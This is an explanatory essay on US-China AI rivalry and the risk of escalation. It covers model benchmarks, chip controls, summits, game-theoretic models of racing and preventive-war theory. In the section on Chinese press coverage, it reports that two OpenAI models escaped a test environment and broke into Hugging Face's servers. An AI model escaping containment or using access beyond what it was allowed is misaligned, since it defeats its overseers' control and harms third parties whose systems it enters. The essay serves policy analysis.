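# AI Competition and Escalation Between the United States and China: Stakes, Hawks and Leaders

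## The rivalry and the question

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence. They compete to build the most capable AI models, to secure the chips and electricity the models need, to control the minerals used in the hardware, and to put AI to military use. Some analysts fear that this competition could push the two nuclear-armed countries into coercion, sabotage or war. Others think these analysts take the slogan of an "AI race" too literally and overlook how calm relations between the two governments have become since late 2025.

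### Where each country stands

People most often compare the two countries' frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The United States leads by some months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind. In July CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model released in June, about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

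Other published figures make the two countries look almost equal. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between their best models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3%. But the measured gap depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 solved 98.6% of one set of competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of them, so that test can hardly show a gap. On a test of rewriting a working program in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of the hidden checks, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 80.1%. The lag in months seems the better guide, since a percentage gap can shrink merely because a test has become too easy for all the models.

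Skill at hacking matters more for the risk of conflict than skill at mathematics, and the American lead in hacking looks wide. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. CAISI gives a wide margin of error for its K3 estimate, which rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Four days earlier, Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, had quoted analysts who thought the same model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

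The British government's AI Security Institute tracks open models, which anyone can download and run and which include many leading Chinese models. It puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The lead therefore appears to be shrinking slowly. These government tests all predate the American releases of autumn 2026, and they exclude anything that laboratories in either country have not released.

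JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report for the bank's clients, rates hardware as the clearest US lead over China in AI, though one constrained by an exposed supply chain and a widening energy gap with China. Companies train and run AI models on huge numbers of specialised chips, and the industry calls the total processing capacity "compute". The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that these controls slow Chinese laboratories now but also give Beijing a strong reason to build its own chip industry. David Edelman, a former White House official, added on the same podcast that China has more slack in its electricity grid and is bringing more new power online. The United States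 has far more private investment in AI ($285.9 billion by the Stanford count that Caixin Global reports), while China leads in research papers and robots.

Minerals give China its strongest leverage over the United States. American industry depends on Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets inside cars, phones, computers and military equipment. China depends on the United States for advanced technology, software and aircraft engines. Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* argues that a leader who exploits the other country's dependence invites retaliation that leaves both countries worse off. Each country therefore has a reason to avoid escalation for now and use the time to end its own dependence.

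Outsiders know least about military uses of AI, which range from hacking and influence operations to software that helps commanders choose targets. JPMorganChase judges that agreed norms for these uses are "lagging dangerously behind capabilities". Neither government has much incentive to disclose its progress or its limits, so each has to estimate the other's strength.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met four times in thirteen months. They agreed to a one-year truce in their trade war in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, and Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September for a three-day summit. Officials extended the truce by two months past its 10 November deadline, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi head into Washington summit* (2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump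 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described much warmth but no settlement over AI chips or export controls.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. An example would be a single system that could draft a contract, debug a program and plan a factory as well as professionals do. Superintelligence is AI far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

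Strategists care about both because of a third idea, decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. For instance, a country whose AI could find and destroy every enemy missile submarine and mobile launcher might no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation.

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, for example, before Iraq had any nuclear weapon. A crisis is a confrontation in which leaders believe that war has become more likely and that they have little time to decide, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

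Escalation is a step that makes a conflict more intense or widens it to new places or methods. In 2025 Trump and China escalated within trade when he raised tariffs on China, at one point to 140%, and China retaliated. Answering a tariff with a cyberattack would have widened the conflict to a new method. Escalation can also be unintended, as when a fighter pilot flies close to a foreign patrol aircraft to warn it off and collides with it.

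Whether threats work depends a good deal on resolve, meaning how much loss or risk a state or leader will accept rather than give way. The 2025 tariffs tested resolve on both sides. According to the Brookings paper on possible pathways, China did not give in and Trump changed course.

A hawk is someone who favours pressure or force over concession in dealing with a rival. One American example is Mike Pompeo, secretary of state in Trump's first term. The same paper lists his return to government among the possible signs of a harder turn. A faction is a group within a government whose members share interests or loyalties and try to influence policy or win posts, such as officials who rose under the same patron and promote one another. A hawk may not belong to any faction, and some factions may care about little except getting jobs for their members.

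### Competing, racing and moving towards conflict

Talk of an "AI race" often fails to distinguish between three things. Two countries can compete hard by spending heavily on data centres, courting the same customers and denying each other parts. They can race at the expense of safety by putting systems into use before anyone has tested them properly, for fear that the other side will get there first. Or they can move towards conflict through threats, sabotage and preparations to fight.

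One can exist without the others. Chan describes a race among American laboratories to reach AGI first, which would put pressure on safety testing even if China had no AI industry. In the past year, hard competition has also coincided with falling tension. Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy dropped the phrase "great power competition" and put technological and economic rivalry at the centre of China policy, and the Brookings paper calls the period that followed one of "relative strategic calm". That calm is hard to reconcile with the view that each new chip restriction or model release is a step towards war.

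Still, Rendall and colleagues describe how racing could make war more likely. A race speeds up the automation of weapons, which leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. It also makes the balance of power harder to judge. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no comparable way to count AI, and the available measures of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore each conclude that they would win a war between them.

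The authors' other great worry is that people will lose control of AI altogether. That could happen even while the two countries are at peace, and it affects the risk of war mainly because of what governments might do out of fear of it.

### The case for alarm and the case against

The argument that AI competition could end in war has four steps:

1. Leaders come to believe that the stakes are enormous, perhaps that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the other for good.
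2. That belief makes bargains harder to strike and to keep. A country that expects to hold a decisive advantage in two years cannot easily persuade its rival today that it will refrain from using it.
3. Hawks in both capitals, and the dispositions of the leaders themselves, push policy further towards pressure.
4. A crisis then runs out of control. Taiwan is the obvious place for one, since China claims the island and a large share of the world's advanced chips come from it.

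Any of these steps could fail. A leader might think AI very important without believing that the first to reach superintelligence takes everything. Hawks can lose the argument, and most crises end without a war. But the steps also affect one another. A president convinced of the first would probably listen more to hawks and run greater risks in a crisis. A war also doesn't require all four steps. The United States and China could fight over Taiwan for reasons much older than AI, in which case AI would worsen the conflict without having caused it.

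Rendall and colleagues take the danger seriously, with reservations. They note that states have launched preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They think Washington or Beijing might risk nuclear war to stop the other from gaining such an advantage through AI, as the United States risked it in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if one side could see that the other's AI was going through an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.

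Some American rhetoric fits the first step of the argument. The paper quotes Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a 2024 proposal from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

The same paper gives several reasons for doubt. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction and so not fight over it. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. China also does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

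Chan and Edelman doubt the premise of a race. Chan calls the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take the technology very seriously, but mainly as something to use in factories, hospitals and government offices. If Chan is right, the first step of the argument is weak in Beijing, whatever people in Washington believe. Edelman agrees that the slogan oversimplifies and thinks that in the United States it mostly rationalises policy after the fact, but differs somewhat from Chan on China, where Edelman thinks the idea of a race runs deeper.

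The political scientist James Fearon, whose work Rendall and colleagues discuss, questions the military premise instead. He argues that countermeasures could make a country's nuclear deterrent hard for even a superintelligent opponent to overcome. A state that could still retaliate would have much less to fear from coming second in the AI race. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

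The two leaders' optimism is a further reason for doubt. The Korea Times reported that Trump and Xi both went into the September summit apparently believing that time was on their side. A leader who expects to be stronger later has no motive for a preventive attack now. But if their confidence extends to the balance of power in AI, they cannot both be right, and whichever government first concluded that it was falling behind for good would have that motive.

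## How high each side thinks the stakes are

American officials mostly describe AI as a contest that one country will win, while Chinese officials mostly describe it as a way to modernise an economy. Both descriptions fit less well during 2026, when Trump began to talk about joint limits on AI and the Chinese Communist Party's leading journal published a warning about human survival.

### What Washington says AI will decide

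The plainest official call for a race came in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The Commission can only advise Congress, which was free to ignore the proposal, so it shows what one group of official advisers believed.

The Trump administration's documents carry more authority. The administration called its July 2025 AI action plan *Winning the Race* and says it wants "global AI dominance". Trump's statement that whoever wins AI wins is vaguer than the Commission's proposal, because it doesn't mention AGI and could refer to markets or weapons as easily as to superintelligence.

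Trump sees a large prize in AI and also doubts the danger, which gives him strong reason to race. On 26 September 2026, just after the Washington summit with Xi, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared warnings that AI could kill everyone to other supposed hoaxes, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a repost of an Al Jazeera report. He opposed working with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

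Mentions of "super intelligence" in American documents written since 29 September are easy to misread as evidence about the stakes, because the term may refer to nothing more than a chatbot. On that day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term, as ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported. China's foreign ministry had already said it "respects" the switch, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

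The fullest argument for very high stakes came from outside government, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness* that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He thought dictators could use it to conquer the world and control their own people completely. He also argued that a long American lead would help with safety, because a country well ahead could slow down without losing its lead and work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

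Rendall and colleagues object that this argument depends on China letting the United States reach superintelligence first, and that it leaves out the chance that an American monopoly would empower a dictator at home. They add that a lead improves safety only if the government uses it to work on safety, which they doubt the current administration would do.

Other Americans accept that the stakes are enormous but reject the race. In a paper that Slashdot covered in March 2025 (*Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*), former Google head Eric Schmidt, then Scale AI head Alexandr Wang, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety opposed such a project because it assumes that rivals would accept permanent inferiority rather than act to prevent it. They also feared that officials would "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. RealClearWire's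 *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), an opinion piece that appealed to Trump's ambitions as a peacemaker, urged him to prevent a superintelligence race by negotiating directly with China.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* agrees that the free world should get powerful AI first, but calls the effect of safety rules on the American lead "too small to matter". It also leaves open whether the effect is negative at all.

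The dispute over chip exports depends on how soon superintelligence will come. In December 2025 Trump agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* defended it by arguing that AI progress had plateaued. Progress in 2026 has made that premise outdated. It still seems right, though, that strict controls make much less sense to someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away.

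The H200 decision also suggests that the administration is not sure superintelligence will soon determine the world order. A president who was sure of that would be unlikely to sell the main rival the equipment to build it. Trump's language has changed as well. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" and remarked of superintelligence, "It may be too super." I can't confidently attribute a single view to Washington from the record as a whole.

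Both remarks appear in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post by the researcher Jacques Thibodeau on the forum LessWrong. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the two leaders wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little.

### Beijing's several races

Kyle Chan sees China as more interested in using AI than in reaching AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to Beijing's policy and constraints on the industry, which both push Chinese developers to compete in other areas, mainly efficiency (getting more from fewer chips), adoption across the economy, and robotics.

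Official planning fits this account. China's five-year plan for 2026–30, which is far more authoritative than any article, promotes "AI Plus", the policy of using AI throughout industry and government. *The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?* (2026) shows the reasoning behind this policy. It appeared in Red Flag Manuscripts, a sister periodical of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. The editors invited three scholars to write, so the essays have the editors' approval but are not statements of policy.

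One of the three, Yang Jianlei, calls AI a tool of production and warns that mistaking it for "digital life" or a rival mind could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yang lists China's strengths as plentiful electricity, a complete range of industries, millions of factories where AI can be tried out, large amounts of data, and a state that can concentrate resources. Yang also lists its weaknesses, which are foreign control of the best training chips, dependence on foreign software, and a habit of following breakthroughs made elsewhere. Yang hopes that foreign restrictions and demand at home will push China away from the Western method of using ever more computing power and electricity.

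It's hard to tell whether China favors a theory in which chips matter less out of conviction or because it is short of advanced chips. Its view might change if it had more of them.

Chinese scholars also question how much there is to gain from AI and whether the rivalry should be seen as a Cold War. According to ChinaTechNews, Jiang Yuhao argues in the policy journal *Cultural Aspect* that heavy spending on AI has brought few productivity gains outside the technology sector. In *Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy*, Su and Jia (2025), academics at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue that comparing AI with nuclear weapons ignores how differently the two technologies work and spread, and that treating the rivalry as a second Cold War leaves out every other country. Both objections could be raised against the Commission's Manhattan Project proposal. Su and Jia's article shows what scholars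 can publish, but it isn't evidence of what Xi thinks.

Beijing may still think the stakes are high. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places AI in a long history of Chinese leaders treating science as a primary means of development and state-building. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) argues that the Party can't separate its pursuit of AI from the need to preserve its own control. A government might think its growth, independence and survival in office depend on AI without believing that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the others.

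### Superintelligence enters the Chinese press

Official Chinese media carried warnings about superintelligence well before November. In January, People's Daily (2026), the Party's newspaper, published a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Peng said that some developed countries were pressing the accelerator to the floor. Zeng replied that AI must not become an "arms race" and that slowing down a little was better than rushing into disaster. Zeng thought that building the first superintelligence might not require international cooperation, but that making it safe for everyone would. An English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), followed in February with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". Although People's Daily chose to publish these views, they are the views of one scientist.

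In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zhong Yan (2026), in *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, used the incident to argue that a growing number of people regard loss of control as a real risk. Zhong blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market, but also opposed refusing to develop AI, and cited Xi's call at that month's World AI Conference for greater awareness of risk alongside innovation. In September the nationalist newspaper Global Times reported a warning from three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translated the report in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

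On 16 November, an article in *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" might leave AI pursuing aims people never intended, and that humanity might not survive the result. According to Thibodeau, Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

Readers disagree about how significant the article is. The Chinese term *zhineng baofa* can also mean an "intelligence burst", which some Chinese readers take to be a surge in capability that need not involve AI improving itself. The sentence about human survival is alarming under either reading. A more serious uncertainty is whether the article signals a change of policy, since it may reflect only the journal's own view and doesn't call for slowing down. A speech by Xi in the same terms, or a new rule for Chinese laboratories, would be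 much better evidence that the leadership had changed its mind.

Chinese labs talk openly about recursive self-improvement, the process that would drive an intelligence explosion. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. That puts the companies one step beyond where Chan put China as a whole.

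### Is the race an American invention?

Rendall and colleagues rely here on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This conclusion is narrower than saying that only Washington promotes a race. It allows for exceptions, and it covers American companies and commentators as well as officials.

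Much of the evidence supports this view. The Chinese texts of 2026 describe superintelligence as a shared danger or an American folly, never as a way for China to gain lasting dominance. Even Aschenbrenner, who argued for an American race, wrote in 2024 of what would happen "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", which implies that it had not yet done so. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

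The claim that China is not racing is less secure. In autumn 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Together with the talk at Zhipu and Tencent, this shows that some Chinese companies want to build it. Wanting to build superintelligence is different from believing that the first country to do so will dominate the rest, but it could lead to much the same behaviour. The Chinese government's public silence is also weak evidence that it isn't racing, because it is secretive and, being behind, would gain little by announcing a race.

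Ó hÉigeartaigh's larger fear is that the claim that China is racing could become self-fulfilling. American officials who believe it would speed up their own programme, and Chinese officials would then see a rival that openly seeks dominance and speed up in turn. So far there is more evidence that the United States has sped up for this reason than that China has. Peng's remark shows that Chinese commentators have noticed the American acceleration, but China's published official response has been to ask for joint rules.

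### How beliefs become choices

A small game shows why these beliefs matter. Its structure comes from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The numbers are invented.

Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 100 points and coming second is worth 20. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one races, its chance rises to 80%. Racing by either country creates a 5% risk of a catastrophe in which each would lose 200 points, an expected loss of 10 points each. Each cell gives the American result first.

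| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| **US races** | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 74 by racing and 60 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 50 by racing and 26 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both race and get 50, although both would have got 60 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

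Now let both governments come to believe that the risk of catastrophe is 20%, so that the expected loss is 40.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
| **US races** | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

A country that expects its rival to hold back now gets 60 points by holding back too and 44 by racing. Mutual restraint has become stable, because neither side gains by abandoning it alone. A smaller prize has the same effect. With the risk back at 5% but second place worth 80 points, a country gets 90 points from mutual restraint and 86 from racing alone.

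In Abraham and colleagues' formula, racing is always the best reply if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*, where *A* is the value of coming first, *B* the value of coming second, *x* the chance that a country that holds back still beats a racing rival, and *c* the expected loss from catastrophe. With the original prizes, the left side is 24, so both countries race if the risk of catastrophe is below 12%.

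Above it, mutual racing remains stable as well. In the second table, a country that is sure its rival will race gets 20 by racing and −4 by holding back. With these numbers, it will race if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to race. A mistaken belief about the other side could therefore make Ó hÉigeartaigh's fiction come true, even if both governments preferred restraint.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same prizes and risks, which they list as a limit of their model. The evidence suggests that the two governments see them differently. Suppose the first table shows the stakes as Washington sees them and the second as Beijing does. Washington would then race whatever Beijing did, and Beijing's best reply would be to race too, so even a Chinese leadership that fully accepted the warning in *Qiushi* would race.

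That bleak result also assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If a second racer raised the risk from 20% to 35%, Beijing would get −10 by joining the race and −4 by staying out, so it would do better to stay out. Anyone who hopes that one country's restraint could last therefore needs to know whether a second reckless programme would add much danger.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a model in which a careful country can reduce the danger by winning. They give racing a 15% risk of catastrophe and a pause none, and let one country be ahead. Depending on the numbers, they find four situations:

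- **Preemption:** the costs of catastrophe seem low enough that both countries race.
- **Trust:** mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so each country's choice depends on what it expects of the other.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it.
- **Safe harmony:** both pause, because catastrophe seems so bad that racing isn't worthwhile even against a racing rival.

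Their formulas give thresholds for pausing when two equally capable countries compete for a winner-take-all prize and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A mutual pause becomes stable once catastrophe seems about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Pausing while the rival keeps racing only makes sense at about 8.9 times. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a less dependable advantage.

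The 15% is the paper's estimate, drawn from surveys of AI researchers that asked somewhat different questions. If it is 5% instead, the level for a stable mutual pause rises from 1.6 to about 2.9. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Dung also co-wrote the paper with Rendall. These ties are a reason to check the assumptions carefully, though anyone can check the algebra.

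The paper's model predicts that the country ahead will be easier to persuade to pause, because it would probably win anyway. Trump draws the opposite conclusion from the American lead and treats any pause as a way of losing it. The paper also argues that governments increasingly perceive the risk, citing open letters, opinion polls and the 2023 safety summit in Britain. Most of that evidence is Western, and Trump's dismissal of the danger in September counts against the claim.

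The expected wait for AGI also matters. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, collecting ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. In the first table, racing alone gains 14 points over mutual restraint. With those payoffs, if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable only if it earns at least 14 points more per round than racing does. If the chance is 10%, about 1.6 points is enough. Governments that think AGI is distant can therefore give more weight to adoption, as long as restraint earns more than racing in the meantime. That advantage disappears if faster development also brings in more money.

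Because the choices repeat, each country can also threaten to race permanently if the other breaks a deal. The threat works only if each can detect cheating, which is why Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize verification.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a harsher choice between cooperation and sabotage. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in a single round both countries choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds, and the possibility of striking first. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. Repetition can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model, so its effect depends heavily on the model's other assumptions. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's game only when it includes dangers that accumulate and threaten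 both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of AGI to others.

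## How a fast shift in power could lead to attack

A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI has a reason to attack before that happens, even if neither side wants a war. Political scientists developed the theory of such preventive attacks long before anyone applied it to AI. Under this theory, a shift in power has to be both large and fast to make an attack worthwhile, and the prospect of nuclear retaliation makes an attack much harder to justify. RAND researchers who studied preventive attack over AI rate the probability of war as low. But the risk depends heavily on what leaders believe AI will do, and those beliefs could change quickly.

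### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

War is puzzling because it destroys things that both sides value. Whatever terms a war ends on, both countries would have done better to agree to those terms beforehand and keep their soldiers and cities. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, makes the point with two players who have to divide $100. They can also go to war, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus the $20). Both would do better with an equal split, or even with a split of $65 and $35. So an explanation of a war has to show why the two sides missed every deal that would have left both better off, as well as what a country hoped to gain by fighting.

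Fearon identifies three obstacles that could stop even clear-headed leaders from making such a deal: private information that they have reason to misrepresent, commitment problems, and disputes over things they cannot divide.

Private information can keep two sides from finding a deal that both would prefer to war. If each player in the $100 game is certain of winning, each expects $80 from war and will refuse anything less, and no split gives both of them $80. Honest talk would correct at least one of them, but leaders often gain from bluffing, so they have trouble being believed. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians held Japan's forces in contempt. Japan couldn't change their minds by announcing how good its forces were, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and revealing how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Governments would have a similar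 problem with AI, because a government that proved it could break into its rival's military networks would also show the rival which weaknesses to fix.

A commitment problem is a situation in which a deal fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. Companies can enforce a contract in court, but no court can make a great power keep an agreement. A commitment problem can cause a war even between two governments that agree completely about which of them is stronger, so better information doesn't remove it.

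Disputes over things that cannot be divided, such as the quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, seem to matter less as a cause of war. Fearon points out that countries can usually pay each other or trade concessions on other matters. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that two states could draw lots for something they cannot share, with odds that match their chances in a war. Each would be as likely to get it as by fighting, and both would avoid the losses of war. But whoever lost the draw might refuse to accept the result, which is again a commitment problem. The same applies to AI. Even if only one country can achieve world dominance, two governments could agree that neither would seek it, if each could trust the other to keep the agreement.

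### How decline can make an attack rational

Preventive attacks arise from commitment problems. Suppose one country is growing stronger relative to another. To avoid an attack while it is still weak, it promises to be generous later. But once it is strong, it will have little reason to keep that promise, and the other country knows this.

Fearon explains that a declining country may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the bad terms it will have to accept in peacetime. He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling much of the Gulf's oil would have given Iraq great leverage over it.

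A rescaled version of Fearon's model shows how far a country must expect to decline before an attack makes sense. The numbers are invented for illustration. Treat everything the two countries dispute as worth 1 in each period of time. The declining country would win a war now with probability *p*, and the war would cost it *c*, measured on the same scale. It weighs the future by *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more it cares about later periods. *V* is what it expects to receive in each later period if it keeps the peace. The most its rival can offer now is everything in the first period, which makes up a share of 1 − *d* of the total. The declining country therefore attacks if

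*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *dV*.

The left side is the value of war now, and the right side is the value of the best peace on offer. Suppose *p* is 0.5, *c* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.9, and the country's chance of winning will fall to 0.4 after the first period. A rival that can set the terms will then leave the country only what it could get by fighting, which is 0.4 minus the cost of 0.1. So *V* is 0.3, and the country attacks. The table compares this with three other cases.

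| What the declining country expects | War now | Best peace | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning chance falls to 0.4 (*V* = 0.3) | 0.40 | 0.37 | Yes |
| Winning chance falls to 0.45 (*V* = 0.35) | 0.40 | 0.415 | No |
| War costs 0.45, and peace brings nothing later (*V* = 0) | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| War costs 0.45, and peace brings domination (*V* = −0.1) | 0.05 | 0.01 | Yes |

With a war cost of 0.1, the country attacks if it expects its later chance of winning to fall below about 0.43. If the cost is 0.45, as it might be with nuclear weapons, the country holds back even if it expects to lose everything in dispute. It then attacks only if it expects something worse, such as the loss of its independence or the fall of its government. So it matters a great deal whether AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage or only a large one.

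The last row does not account for the chance that losing a war would also leave the country dominated. If defeat brought the same domination as peace, war in that row would be worth 0.00 and peace 0.01, so the country would narrowly choose not to attack. It would attack only if *V* fell below −0.125. Even a government that expects to be dominated might therefore not attack if it thinks losing a war would bring the same result sooner.

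Whether the country attacks depends on how fast power shifts as well as how far. If the fall from 0.5 to 0.4 in the first row came in two steps of 0.05, the country would not attack at either step, because its rival would have time to compensate it along the way. The country would also not attack if it gave the future much less weight, with *d* at 0.5, because the best peace in the first row would then be worth 0.65.

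Under Powell's more general condition, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than what the two sides together gain by not fighting. In Powell's model the declining country makes the offers, so it keeps that gain and has less reason to attack. When both countries care greatly about the future and war would destroy a tenth of what they dispute, the declining country attacks only if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 11 percentage points. When war would destroy a third, a declining country that starts with an even chance of winning would not attack however far it expected that chance to fall.

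Powell also argues that, even without a sudden shift in power, a country may attack because deterring a rival indefinitely would cost more than trying once to remove the threat. An AI arms race with no end in sight would strengthen that motive, although the destruction a nuclear war would cause would weaken it.

A large advantage from striking first creates another commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that whichever country strikes first wins with probability 0.65, and that each side loses 0.1 of the value of the disputed prize by fighting. Striking first then raises a country's chance of winning by 0.3, which is more than the two sides' combined losses of 0.2, so no peaceful division is safe from a surprise attack. Fearon doubts that this has often caused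 a war by itself. Even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in attacking first did not reason this way. More plausibly, an advantage from striking first leaves fewer safe deals available, which makes other disputes harder to settle. AI could have this effect if it produced cyberweapons that could blind an opponent for a few hours.

### How large, fast, lasting and visible the shift would be

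Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. According to Clark, in *Import AI 430*, their framework has four variables:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how well a preventive attack would work
- what it would cost
- how sure leaders are that the rival will eventually fight them or make extreme demands

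The first and last of these determine *V* in the inequality, while the other two correspond roughly to *p* and *c*. In their view, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, the change to be rapid, and the first country to keep its lead.

The size of the shift is the most speculative part. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers that disagree about it. Contributor Karl Mueller lists four capabilities that people have claimed AGI could give a state: attacks that others cannot defend against, a defence that could stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and propaganda strong enough to transform a rival's politics. Any of these would greatly change the balance of power, but a state would not automatically gain any of them by having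 a system that does most office work better than people.

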